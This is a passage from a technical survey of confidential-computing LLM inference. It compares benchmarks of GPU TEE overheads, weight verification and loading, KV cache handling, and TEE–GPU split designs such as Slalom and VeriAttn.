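Turning overlap off speeds up the protected server, recovering 57% of its performance loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from running without overlap, which also slows the unprotected server.

Yin and Wang also wrote a worker-thread patch of about 30 lines. With 512 requests, it raised protected throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, closing about half of the gap to the 6,020 reached without protection. They say the patch recovers up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched server's throughput as a share of unprotected throughput. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test, although a version for the older H200 gave a gain of 6 to 7%.

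The two teams disagree about whether the launches cause the delay. Yin and Wang rule them out because running without graphs slowed the protected and unprotected servers equally. In their profile, nearly all the delay occurred in 1,138 small copies from CPU to GPU, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. But merging some of these copies or reusing their memory changed the time per token by a millisecond or less, out of a gap of almost nine milliseconds. The CPU may have been waiting for something else during the copies.

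Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement. A step for 128 requests took more than 20 milliseconds, long enough for the CPU to queue launches while the GPU was still busy. A step for eight requests took 4.5 milliseconds, which left less time to do this. When neither side overlapped its steps, the results agree closely. Protection added 0.33 to 0.36 milliseconds to each step on the B200, at all three load levels, and 0.36 milliseconds on the B300. A third of a millisecond per step is therefore a reasonable estimate of the overhead that remains on one GPU when the server uses graphs.

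### Splitting a model over several GPUs

Asad and Grunseid found that bandwidth on four B200s with encrypted NVLink fell by 11 to 12% when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data and by about 18% when their compute units did. They report a 10% loss for two common group exchanges, but the speeds they list fell by 16% (from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second) and 13% (from 149 to 130). A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

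Encryption is not the main cause of that delay. Verma and Drean found an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s and 9 to 13 on Hopper GPUs, even though Hopper links carry plaintext. They suspect that bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware is the main cause.

How often the GPUs have to exchange data depends on how the operator divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across all the GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs must then add these results together (an all-reduce) before any of them can continue. This usually happens twice per layer. The NVLink switches can normally do the addition, but not on encrypted data, so protected Blackwell GPUs have to do it themselves. Other divisions, such as giving each GPU a set of complete layers, need fewer of these exchanges.

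Verma and Drean tested Kimi K2.6, a very large model, under standard vLLM with tensor parallelism across four and eight GPUs. With a single request, the server kept 59% of its unprotected speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73% on four and 68% on eight.

With patched SGLang and graphs, the losses from protection were far smaller. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but uses six billion per token. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, the loss was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, and 1.5% over four. These are medians of five runs in each mode and the most reliable numbers in the paper. Four protected GPUs also produced about 97% as many tokens per second as eight, so the extra four added little throughput for this model and load.

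Protection reduces throughput by a larger percentage when answers are short. On eight GPUs, again with 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens, 10.1% for 512 and 7.0% for 1,024, compared with about 3% for 2,048. Converted to time, these losses amount to a roughly constant 0.7 to 1.0 seconds per group of 32 requests, which is a larger share of the total when answers are short.

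Asad and Grunseid attribute this fixed overhead to prefill. During prefill, the GPUs combine results for every token of the prompt at once, and the encrypted links limit their speed. In a decode step, the GPUs combine results for only one token per request and spend most of the step reading weights from memory.

This is probably not the whole explanation, and something else in the handling of each request may contribute. If it were, the loss should grow with prompt length, but the results are mixed. In a test with 256-token answers and attention split over two GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% for 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% for 32,000-token prompts. With a different model and no tensor parallelism, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. In the recommended configuration on eight GPUs, with 2,048-token answers and 16 requests, prompts of 32,768 tokens showed no loss. The drop in bandwidth also looks too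 small. Links that lose at most 18% of their speed would cause a 14.4% loss only if the GPUs spent more than three quarters of their time on exchanges.

### Results from H100s, H200s and CPUs

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, tested a single H100 on Google's cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B (from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second) and by 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B (from 994 to 820). They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected throughput.

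Time to first token, the wait before an answer begins, also rose by 22% and 28%. Much of the increase probably came from queueing. Mistral received ten requests a second, whereas in a separate test the unprotected server finished only about 1.5 a second with 100 requests in progress. If the requests in the two tests were of similar length, a long queue must have formed.

That separate test is more useful for planning a service because it shows that a modest loss of capacity can make users wait much longer when a server is nearly full. The protected server running the larger model stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one improved until about 40. At 32 requests, the protected server completed 13% fewer requests per second than the unprotected one, and its median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds on the unprotected server.

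Schambach and colleagues tested an H200 under TDX with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with prompts and answers of 128 tokens. They report a throughput overhead of 62.8% at batch size 1, falling to 35.0% at batch size 64. They probably divided the drop in throughput by the protected throughput rather than the unprotected one, because they also report that the time between tokens rose by 35.2% at batch size 64, which corresponds to a throughput loss of 26%. If so, protection reduced throughput by about 39% at batch size 1 and 26% at batch size 64.

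Inference without a GPU has different overheads. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel processors. They work at ETH Zurich, but Intel supplied hardware and some of the funding, so the study is not wholly independent. On a single processor, SGX added about 5 to 6% overhead compared with running directly on the machine, and TDX added about 5.5 to 11%. An ordinary virtual machine added 2 to 5%, so only part of the TDX overhead comes from TDX itself.

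Inference repeatedly reads the weights from memory, and the researchers found that memory encryption was a major source of the overhead. On two processors, which the 70-billion-parameter version needs, the TDX loss rose to 12–24%. Data passing between the processors also needs encryption, and the TDX software ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use. SGX did much worse on two processors, with overheads of up to 230%.

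Chrapek and colleagues also rented a confidential H100 and found losses of only 4 to 8% with Llama 2 7B. At the cloud prices they used, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU when batches were small. The costs were equal at a batch size of 128, and longer prompts also made the GPU cheaper at a batch size of four. A CPU is therefore a realistic option for a small model with light traffic.

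| Benchmark | Hardware and software | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests | 1.5% or about 3% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, standard vLLM | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests | 21% |
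| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1–64 | probably 39–26% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, serving program not named | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15–17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, vLLM 0.8.5 | Llama 2 7B, various batches | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One or two Intel CPUs, TDX | Llama 2 | 5.5–11% or 12–24% |

Fixed delays account for much of the disagreement. If protection adds one millisecond, a 20-millisecond step becomes 5% longer, while a two-millisecond step becomes 50% longer. Small batches, small models, fast GPUs and efficient software all shorten steps. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The H200 test used compressed weights and a server optimised for NVIDIA's chips, which probably made its unprotected steps very short.

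The software version also matters. Schambach and colleagues used release 0.17 of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program. NVIDIA has since adapted it to confidential mode. Verma and Drean tested version 1.3 and found that confidential mode increased the time between tokens by as little as 1% on Blackwell.

The overhead of a trusted execution environment depends on the workload. Yin and Wang found a loss of only 1.1% on a server that received 1.19 requests a second, because the path between CPU and GPU was idle most of the time. Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, saves time on an ordinary GPU but adds exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

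NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98% of unprotected performance. The B200 results make this believable for patched software and suitable workloads, but an operator who turns on protection in a standard release should expect much lower performance. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* makes a similar claim, without a figure, for the newer Rubin generation, which none of these teams tested.

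### Tuning without GPU timers

Confidential mode also restricts the tools engineers use to find such problems. NVIDIA limits the GPU's fine-grained timers, like its performance counters, to prevent leaks. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual timing function could return negative durations.

Unreliable timings affect speed as well as diagnosis. Serving programs include an autotuner, which times several versions of a GPU kernel and keeps the fastest, so it may keep a slow one if the timings are unreliable. The patched SGLang reads a different GPU clock that still works.

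NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, runs in confidential mode but switches off its tracing of GPU work. Engineers can still profile the CPU side and monitor throughput, latency, power and GPU utilisation for indirect clues. Low utilisation with low power suggests that the GPU is waiting for its scheduler. Asad and Grunseid interpret high utilisation with reduced throughput as a sign of encrypted traffic between GPUs. They had to enable a debug mode to see individual launches. Because this mode slows the system, they used those runs only to locate delays and took their throughput figures from other runs.

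An operator can profile the same model with protection off, but a fault like the blocked copy appears only with protection on. The restrictions also help explain why two careful teams could trace similar losses to different causes.

Speed tests cannot show whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues ran their server with Secure Boot, the check on start-up software, switched off. Schambach and colleagues used a pre-production Intel system whose attestation quotes Intel's library could not verify, so their attestation tests skipped that signature check, along with any GPU measurements their verifier did not recognise. These omissions would not necessarily have changed the number of tokens per second, and a server that left some of its traffic unencrypted would probably have been faster.

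## Loading, identifying and swapping model weights

The speed tests above began with the weights already in GPU memory. A confidential server first has to fetch the weights, usually from a disk or storage service that the operator controls, and check that they are the right ones. Software inside the confidential virtual machine does this check. A relying party learns the result only if the software records it, for example in a runtime register, or if the measured code would refuse any other weights.

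### Checking the file

The simplest check is to hash the whole file and compare the result with a reference value. The software must hash the same bytes that it loads. If it hashes the file on the host's disk and then reads it again for loading, the operator can substitute another file between the two reads. The server can avoid this by first copying the file into private memory, which takes 140 gigabytes for the 70-billion-weight model from the first section. It can instead hash each piece on its way to the GPU, but then it has to hold all requests until it has hashed the last piece and checked the result.

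A hash tree lets the server check any part of the file separately. The Linux kernel feature dm-verity uses one to verify each disk block when a program reads it. With blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes of 32 bytes, one block holds 128 hashes. The 140-gigabyte file has about 34 million blocks. Their hashes fill another 267,029 blocks (1.1 gigabytes). The hashes of those blocks fill 2,087 blocks, the next level fills 17, and the last fits in one. The hash of that last block, the root hash, identifies the entire file. To verify one block of weights, the kernel hashes it and the four blocks above it in the tree, and it can skip those it has already verified.

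If the boot parameters contain the root hash and the launch measurement covers those parameters, the measurement also identifies the weights, without the need to hash the whole file at startup. If an operator later alters a block, reading that block causes an error. The kernel does not detect damage in blocks that no program reads, but this hardly matters for weights, because the loader normally reads them all.

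A signed manifest is a list of files and their hashes with the publisher's signature. Large models usually come as dozens of files, so publishers need such a list anyway. The measured software contains the publisher's public key instead of a hash, so the publisher can release new weights without changing any measurement. The attestation then shows only that the server accepts whatever this publisher has signed. An operator could supply an older version with a known flaw unless the server enforces a minimum version number. To show a relying party which version is running, the software also has to extend a register with the manifest's hash.

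Designers face the same choice with container images, the packaged programs that a cluster downloads after a virtual machine has started. In C8s, Asad and colleagues support both a measured list of permitted images and a measured key that must have signed each image. They write that the list gives the stronger hardware guarantee but scales poorly because every change requires a new measured configuration, so they use the signing key by default for platforms with many customers. C8s can also encrypt images and release the key only to approved environments. This keeps an image secret but does not prove to a verifier which image is running.

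### From the file to GPU memory

None of these methods checks the tensors (arrays of weights) in GPU memory. A loader may convert the numbers to another format, merge several matrices into one, or split each matrix across GPUs. The bytes in GPU memory then differ from those on disk, so their hash would not match the publisher's.

A relying party has to infer that the tensors in GPU memory are correct from the fact that the measured loader read verified bytes, the encrypted channel delivered them unaltered, and the GPU's firewall has kept the host out since. If a bug in the loader scrambles a matrix, or another program in the same virtual machine overwrites one, the measurements don't change. A program on the GPU could hash the tensors in place, but somebody would have to publish a reference value for each way of converting and slicing them.

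### How reference values multiply

Many operators run a modified version of the developer's file, such as a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Asad and Grunseid tested models in four number formats. Suppose a developer supports two versions of a model, each in three formats, and customers have trained 20 adapters. If the server keeps adapters in separate files, the verifier needs 6 + 20 = 26 reference values. If the operator merges each adapter into the weights, the verifier may need 6 × 20 = 120. The shorter list would also allow an adapter trained for one version of the model to run on the other, so the verifier needs a further rule about which pairs may run together. An update to the base model can invalidate all the pairs.

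No single organisation can publish all these values. The developer can publish hashes of its own releases, but the hospital has to supply the hash of the adapter it trained on its own notes. Quantised copies often come from a third party or the operator. The verifier can't tell from the two hashes alone whether a quantised file derives from the original, so it has to trust whoever converted it. If the conversion always gives identical output, another party can repeat it and compare the results. The conversion program could also run inside a TEE and sign a statement that links the two hashes.

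Asad and colleagues use the latter approach for container images. Their build system runs in a TEE and signs a statement linking the source code to the finished image. The operator separately signs the list of images that may run. Splitting the signatures this way would also suit weights, since the person who can vouch for a conversion may not be the one who should approve the model for use on patient notes.

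### Attesting a property of the model

A hash also doesn't tell the hospital whether the model is accurate or what data went into it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, applies the word attestation to assurances about properties such as performance, fairness and robustness. Some of what it describes is ordinary paperwork, in which a company documents the approved uses of a model. A TEE can produce stronger evidence by running the test itself:

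1. It loads the weights W, a test set T and a scoring program E, and hashes all three.
2. It runs the test.
3. It signs a statement containing the three hashes and the score.

A server that later loads W attests to the same hash, which the verifier uses to match the server to the score. The verifier can then accept "any weights that scored at least 90% on T under E". It needs reference values for T and E but not for individual models, so a new adapter or quantised copy needs only a new test. The evaluator can also keep the test questions secret from the developer, and the developer can keep the weights secret from the evaluator. For a claim about training data, the TEE has to run the training and sign the hashes of the data, the training code and the resulting weights.

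RAND lists research papers on both kinds of evidence, including *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl and colleagues and work by Duddu and colleagues on the distribution of training data. It also lists AICert, a prototype from the company Mithril Security meant to make a model's training traceable. In August 2025 AICert was still under development, and RAND advised against using it in production.

Asad and Grunseid did not attest any properties, but their benchmarks allow a rough estimate of how much time attestation would add on current GPUs. On an unpatched server, Qwen3-8B produced 6,805 tokens a second with protection and 11,137 without. A test of 10,000 questions with 256-token answers would take about six minutes instead of four, and would have to be run once for each set of weights. Attesting training would add more time, because the whole run has to take place under protection. On eight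 B200s, one training step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. With 8-bit numbers it took 24% longer. These figures leave out the time to hash the training data.

A signed score measures the model's performance on the test set, not on patients' questions in general. If the developer trained the model on the test questions, the TEE will correctly compute and sign a misleadingly high score.

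### Loading 140 gigabytes

Asad and Grunseid report that data copies from the CPU to a B200 GPU at 51.6 gigabytes a second without protection and 3.5 with it. At these rates, copying 140 gigabytes takes 2.7 seconds without protection and 40 seconds with it. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a protected rate of about 10 gigabytes a second, which would cut the 40 seconds to 14.

They do not explain the difference, but the lower figure may come from a test that used fairly small pieces. In their other results, protected copies reached 1.9 gigabytes a second in 64-kilobyte pieces, 4.9 in 256-kilobyte pieces and 9.6 in 64-megabyte pieces. Copying also slowed from 10.2 gigabytes a second with one thread to 5.4 with sixteen. Other teams' results for large copies range from about 6 gigabytes a second on an H100 (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024, *PipeLLM*) to 11 on a B300. Ten gigabytes a second is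 thus a reasonable estimate for a loader that copies large pieces.

| Step | Gigabytes per second | Time for 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy to unprotected B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 51.6 | 2.7 s |
| Copy to protected B200, lower figure (Asad and Grunseid) | 3.5 | 40 s |
| Copy to protected B200, large pieces (Asad and Grunseid) | about 10 | 14 s |
| Copy to protected H100 (Tan and colleagues) | 5.8 | 24 s |
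| Copy to protected B300, one process (Yin and Wang) | 11.3 | 12 s |
| Copy to protected B300, several processes (Yin and Wang) | 34.2 | 4.1 s |
| Hashing, assumed rate | 2 | 70 s |

Asad and Grunseid conclude that each GPU can use only about one CPU core's worth of encryption at a time. Yin and Wang show that a loader can get around this limit by using separate processes, each with its own CUDA context (a program's session with the GPU). Asad and Grunseid's threads all shared one context, so the limit seems to apply to each context rather than to the GPU.

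Yin and Wang's loader, which keeps a pool of contexts, cut the loading time of GPT-OSS-120B on a B300 from 287 to 8.4 seconds. Both runs used confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference compares two loaders, although the abstract presents it as a slowdown from confidential mode. In 287 seconds even a single context could have moved more than three terabytes, many times the size of the model. Limited bandwidth therefore can't account for most of the default loader's time. The cause is probably the fixed delay on each small copy, which Yin and Wang put at about 330 microseconds. Opening contexts for eight workers took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9, a total of 9.1 seconds, so the 8.4-second figure probably leaves out part of this work.

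Hashing the weights may take longer than copying them. None of these studies timed the hashing, so the 70 seconds in the table is calculated from the two gigabytes a second assumed in the first section. Schambach and colleagues timed attestation on a server with TDX and an H200. The CPU and GPU reports took 1.16 seconds on average, and checking the application added only 0.015 seconds, but the application was a trivial program that exits immediately.

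The example takes 84 seconds (70 + 14) if the server hashes the file before copying it, and about 70 if it does both at once. More cores do not speed up an ordinary hash of a single file, since each step depends on the one before, but they can hash the blocks of a tree or the files of a manifest in parallel. At the assumed rate, this would take eight cores about nine seconds. Weights stored under AES-GCM need no separate hash to detect tampering, because decryption checks their tags. Asad and Grunseid give 13.9 gigabytes a second for AES-GCM on one core, or ten seconds for this file.

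### Swapping models under a deadline

Slow loading matters little when a server keeps one model for weeks, but a service that offers more models than its GPU can hold must load them repeatedly. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested repeated loading on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. They used three models of seven or eight billion parameters, with files of 16, 17 and 27 gigabytes, and allowed only one model in GPU memory at a time. Each run lasted 20 minutes, with requests that arrived irregularly, in bursts, or in a gradual rise and fall. Each request had a deadline of 40, 60 or 80 seconds.

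The researchers also compared four scheduling strategies. The simplest waited until a model had enough requests for its most efficient batch. The one that met the most deadlines chose its batch size by the rule

batch size < arrival rate × (deadline − time to load and process).

In an illustrative case, two requests arrive each second and each must be answered within 40 seconds. A model that takes 10 seconds to load and answer can then wait for a batch of 60. If protection raises the 10 seconds to 20, the largest possible batch falls to 40. The researchers show their actual loading times only in a chart. Using smaller batches met more deadlines but gave much lower throughput than the other strategies.

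| | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests finished within 40 seconds | 50% | 70% |
| Requests finished within 60 seconds | 70% | 85% |
| Requests finished within 80 seconds | over 90% | over 90% |

Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31 to 41%. Once loaded, a model processed requests equally fast with or without protection, so Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute the slowdown to loading. Even the unprotected GPU spent less than half its time on inference.

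This was a demanding test, since the three files total 60 gigabytes and could have stayed on the GPU together, leaving less room for batches. The results apply better to a service with dozens of models. The pooled loader described above came later and would probably reduce the loss. A service that hashes a model at every swap would lose more time, unless it keeps verified copies in the virtual machine's private memory.

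### Encrypting the next layer in advance

When a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the server has to load part of the weights during every pass. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which needs 132 gigabytes, on an 80-gigabyte H100. The serving program, FlexGen, kept some layers in CPU memory and copied each one to the GPU when it was needed. Turning on protection cut the transfer rate over the bus from about 64 gigabytes a second to about 6, and throughput fell by up to 88.2%. When they fine-tuned OPT-30B with a similar technique, protection reduced throughput by 36.2%.

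PipeLLM encrypts a layer while the GPU is still computing an earlier one. The encrypted channel's message counter makes this difficult, because PipeLLM has to predict both which data the GPU will need and what the counter will be by then.

1. It picks out weights and cache by the size of the copies, usually over 128 kilobytes, and looks for a pattern, such as layers that return in the same order on every pass.
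2. It encrypts the expected layer with a counter value slightly ahead of the current one. It also makes the original data read-only, so that any attempt to change them triggers an alert.
3. When the serving program requests a copy, PipeLLM checks that the prepared layer is the right one. If the counter is still too low, it sends one-byte dummy messages until the values match. If the counter has already passed the predicted value, it discards the ciphertext and encrypts the layer again.

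PipeLLM keeps prepared ciphertext in private memory until it has confirmed the prediction. If the host could see discarded ciphertext and the later message that used the same counter value, it could learn something about both.

PipeLLM kept the loss below 19.6% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters and required no changes to the serving programs. It depends on a predictable order, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it adds new side channels, which are ways for an observer to infer secrets from timing or other traces. *TZ-LLM* (2026) applies a related idea to models on personal devices. According to the overview *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), TZ-LLM decrypts each layer during the forward pass inside TrustZone, Arm's TEE, with little added delay.

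### Moving the KV cache out of the GPU

When many conversations are in progress, a server may move some of their KV caches to CPU memory and bring them back later. The 10,000-token conversation from the first section has a 3.3-gigabyte cache, which takes 0.06 seconds to restore at 51.6 gigabytes a second and 0.33 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second. The server could instead recompute the cache by running prefill again. Confidential mode slows copying far more than computation, so recomputing becomes relatively more attractive.

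Tan and colleagues ran OPT-30B under vLLM and found little difference between the two modes at low request rates. Once GPU memory filled up and swapping began, the loss grew to as much as 52.8%. They describe this figure as a drop in throughput in one place and as added latency in another. Most of the delay came from reloading caches into GPU memory, because the GPU sat idle while the CPU encrypted them.

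Yin and Wang's results suggest that Asad and Grunseid are too strict in advising operators never to move the cache out of a protected GPU. On Yin and Wang's B300, protection raised the time to first token by 131% when the server had to restore caches, but turning off overlap scheduling reduced the increase to 2%. A policy that took likely reuse into account when moving caches cut the wait on a protected server by a factor of almost three. These are single runs, so they show that software can remove much of the delay, but not exactly how much.

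The slowdown from confidential mode also depends on the amount of swapping. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a paper on keeping users' data apart within one server, includes tests on an H100 in confidential mode. Its figures imply that confidential mode alone lowered the maximum request rate by only about 3% in a set-up with little cache swapping.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Large services often run prefill on one group of GPUs and decode on another, so that long prompts do not interrupt answers in progress. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls this the industry standard and notes that each request's full KV cache, about 256 megabytes in its example, has to cross the network. On ordinary servers, the network card can usually read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the cache has to go from the prefill GPU to its CPU, across the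 network to the decode server's CPU, and then to the decode GPU.

The cache crosses two encrypted links between CPU and GPU. At ten gigabytes a second, 256 megabytes take 26 milliseconds per link, or 51 in total, and the 3.3-gigabyte cache takes 0.66 seconds across both. Network transfer and encryption between the machines add more time. These are estimates, because nobody appears to have published a benchmark of such a split across confidential machines. *Here is a GIFT* comes closest, testing a server based on DistServe, a program that separates the two phases, on a single H100 machine in confidential mode. The 2.4% overhead it reports is what its isolation method adds to an already protected server.

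Before sending a cache, the prefill machine must also verify the decode machine. In Asad and colleagues' C8s, machines can do this with certificates that they receive only after passing attestation. The usual protocol sends caches only from prefill to decode, so when the hospital asks a second question about the same patient, the prefill machine has to recompute the cache for the earlier conversation or fetch it from a separate store. That store must either run in a TEE or hold only ciphertext.

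## Splitting a model between secure and ordinary hardware

Most GPUs have no confidential mode. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes mature support as largely confined to NVIDIA's recent server chips. On other machines only the CPU can run a TEE, and early CPU TEEs had very little memory. The SGX processors used in *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) offered 128 megabytes of protected memory, while VGG16, a common image classifier of the time, had 550 megabytes of weights. An enclave that needed more memory had to move encrypted pages in and out, which was slow. Arm's TrustZone, on phones and embedded devices, typically has only 16 to 64 megabytes, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026). A single matrix in one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion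 parameters, takes 112 megabytes.

Confidential virtual machines have since removed the memory limit on servers, but a CPU is still much slower than a GPU. In *SpliTEE* (2026), a GPU was 10 to 27 times faster than a CPU under TDX at generating answers of up to 800 tokens.

Researchers have therefore tried to divide the work so that the TEE holds the secrets and does the light calculations, while an ordinary GPU, which the attacker may control, does the heavy multiplication. On a rented server, the aim is to hide the user's input from the operator and catch wrong answers. On a phone, the aim is to hide the developer's model weights from the phone's owner. The server methods are mathematically sound but add a lot of overhead. Most of the low-overhead methods for hiding weights have turned out to be breakable.

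### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Slalom sends every linear layer of a network to the GPU. A linear layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a fixed weight matrix W. The enclave computes everything else, which is about 1.5% of the work when VGG16 runs on a CPU. The enclave must also check that the GPU's output y equals xW, using less computation than the multiplication would take.

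Tramèr and Boneh use a test that Freivalds published in 1977. Before any request arrives, the enclave picks a random vector s, computes Ws and keeps both secret. When the GPU returns y, the enclave tests whether

y · s = x · (Ws).

If y = xW, the two sides are always equal. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each side takes 4,096 multiplications, so the test takes 8,192. Computing xW takes about 16.8 million.

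A wrong answer can pass only by luck. Let d = y − xW be the error. The test passes only if d · s = 0. If the answer is wrong, at least one entry of d is not zero, say the first, and the condition becomes

d₁s₁ = −(d₂s₂ + d₃s₃ + …).

Whatever the other entries of s are, only one value of s₁ satisfies this equation. Slalom rounds all numbers to integers and calculates modulo a prime, so division by d₁ always gives exactly one result. The enclave drew s₁ at random from a set S and kept it hidden from the GPU, so the error passes the test with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in the set. Repeating the test with k independent vectors lowers this to 1/|S|ᵏ. Over n layers, the probabilities add up to at most n/|S|ᵏ.

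In Slalom, S has about a million values and the enclave tests each layer twice, so an error in one layer has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. For a 50-layer network, the chance that an error passes in any layer is at most one in 22 billion. The rounding lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in the image classifiers that Tramèr and Boneh tested.

The enclave can reuse s for every layer and every request because it never sends s to the GPU. It also needs only s and the products Ws instead of W, which reduces the data it needs for VGG16 from 550 megabytes to 36.

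This test covers the weights that the GPU actually uses, which a hash of the weight file does not. The enclave checks each result against the W it started with, so a GPU that multiplies by different weights will fail, even if the cause is a faulty loader. The relying party needs only an attestation of the enclave and of the weights from which the enclave computed Ws, with no report from the GPU.

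### Hiding the input

The test leaves x visible to the GPU. To hide it, the enclave picks a random vector r in advance and computes rW. It later sends x + r, and the GPU returns

(x + r)W = xW + rW.

The enclave subtracts rW to get xW. Because the arithmetic is modulo a prime, x + r is equally likely to take any value, whatever x is, so it reveals nothing about x to the GPU. This technique, called blinding, does not hide the weights, which Slalom leaves visible to the GPU.

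The enclave can use each r only once. If it blinds two inputs with the same r, the host can subtract one message from the other:

(x₁ + r) − (x₂ + r) = x₁ − x₂.

The mask cancels out, leaving the difference between two secret inputs. If the host knows one of them, perhaps because it submitted that request itself, it can work out the other.

Each new r needs its own rW, which takes the same 16.8 million multiplications to compute as xW. The enclave therefore does as much work with blinding as without it, but it can do that work in a quiet period before the request and store the encrypted results outside its own memory. Tramèr and Boneh consider this practical when data arrive at irregular intervals and then need quick processing.

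Slalom was tested on a desktop SGX processor and an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card. Compared with running the whole network in the enclave, it raised throughput 6 to 20 times when it only checked the GPU's results, and 4 to 11 times when it also blinded the data sent to the GPU. The second range excludes the time needed to prepare the blinding masks. The unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so even without blinding, Slalom reached at most 40% of the GPU's speed.

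### Why language models are harder

Blinding works because W is fixed and the enclave can multiply it by r ahead of time. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the attention step multiplies two matrices that both come from the user's text: the queries Q and the keys K. If the enclave masks them with random matrices A and B, the GPU computes

(Q + A)(K + B)ᵀ = QKᵀ + QBᵀ + AKᵀ + ABᵀ,

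where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The enclave can prepare ABᵀ in advance, but QBᵀ and AKᵀ depend on the user's text. Each is as much work as the product QKᵀ that the enclave wanted to hand over.

The amount of data is also a problem. Attention compares every token in the prompt with the others, and the softmax function then turns the scores into proportions. Softmax is not linear, so in Slalom's division of labour the GPU has to send the scores to the enclave, and the enclave has to send the proportions back. A prompt of 6,000 tokens gives 36 million scores per attention head. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that makes 37 billion scores, or 74 gigabytes at two bytes each. A program could leave out about half of them, because tokens do not attend to later tokens. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports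 a transfer rate of 15 gigabytes a second on its test machine. At that rate, the full set takes about five seconds in each direction.

During decode, the transfers are smaller but more frequent. Each layer alternates between linear steps on the GPU and other steps in the TEE, so one processor is idle while the other runs. This requires about four exchanges per layer, or 128 per token in a 32-layer model.

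Chen and colleagues, some from the company Zero Gravity Labs, gave up privacy to reduce this traffic. Their system, VeriAttn, runs all of attention on the GPU, which sees the user's data, and the TEE only checks the results. Softmax requires exponentials, which Freivalds' test can't check, so the TEE uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. It raises each exponential the GPU returns to a secret whole-number power and multiplies the results together. The logarithm of this product should equal the sum of the original scores, each multiplied by its secret number.

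The GPU uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic here, which rounds results, so the TEE has to accept small differences. Chen and colleagues set the tolerance from honest runs. A dishonest GPU could make changes smaller than the tolerance, so this guarantee is weaker than Slalom's.

The VeriAttn tests used a TDX machine with an NVIDIA H20 GPU and models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than a plain split in Slalom's style and 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than the TEE alone. For answers of 10,000 tokens, it was 3.9 to 5.4 times faster per token than the plain split and 2.2 to 3.2 times faster than the TEE alone. The plain split was therefore slower for long answers than running everything on the CPU inside the TEE.

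*SpliTEE* divides the work as Slalom does but uses a weaker mask. It blinds the inputs with differentially private noise, which limits how much the data sent to the GPU reveals about an input but doesn't hide the input completely.

### Keeping only some layers secret

A developer who puts a model on customers' devices has to hide the weights W themselves. One approach puts only the sensitive layers in the TEE. DarkneTZ, a design from 2020, runs a network's last layers in TrustZone and the rest outside it, on the grounds that the last layers reveal most about the training data.

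*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) criticises designs that use a rule of thumb to choose, after training, which layers to put in the TEE. Developers usually start from a public model and fine-tune it on private data, which may change every layer, including those outside the TEE. An attacker can combine the exposed layers with the public model and reconstruct much of the rest.

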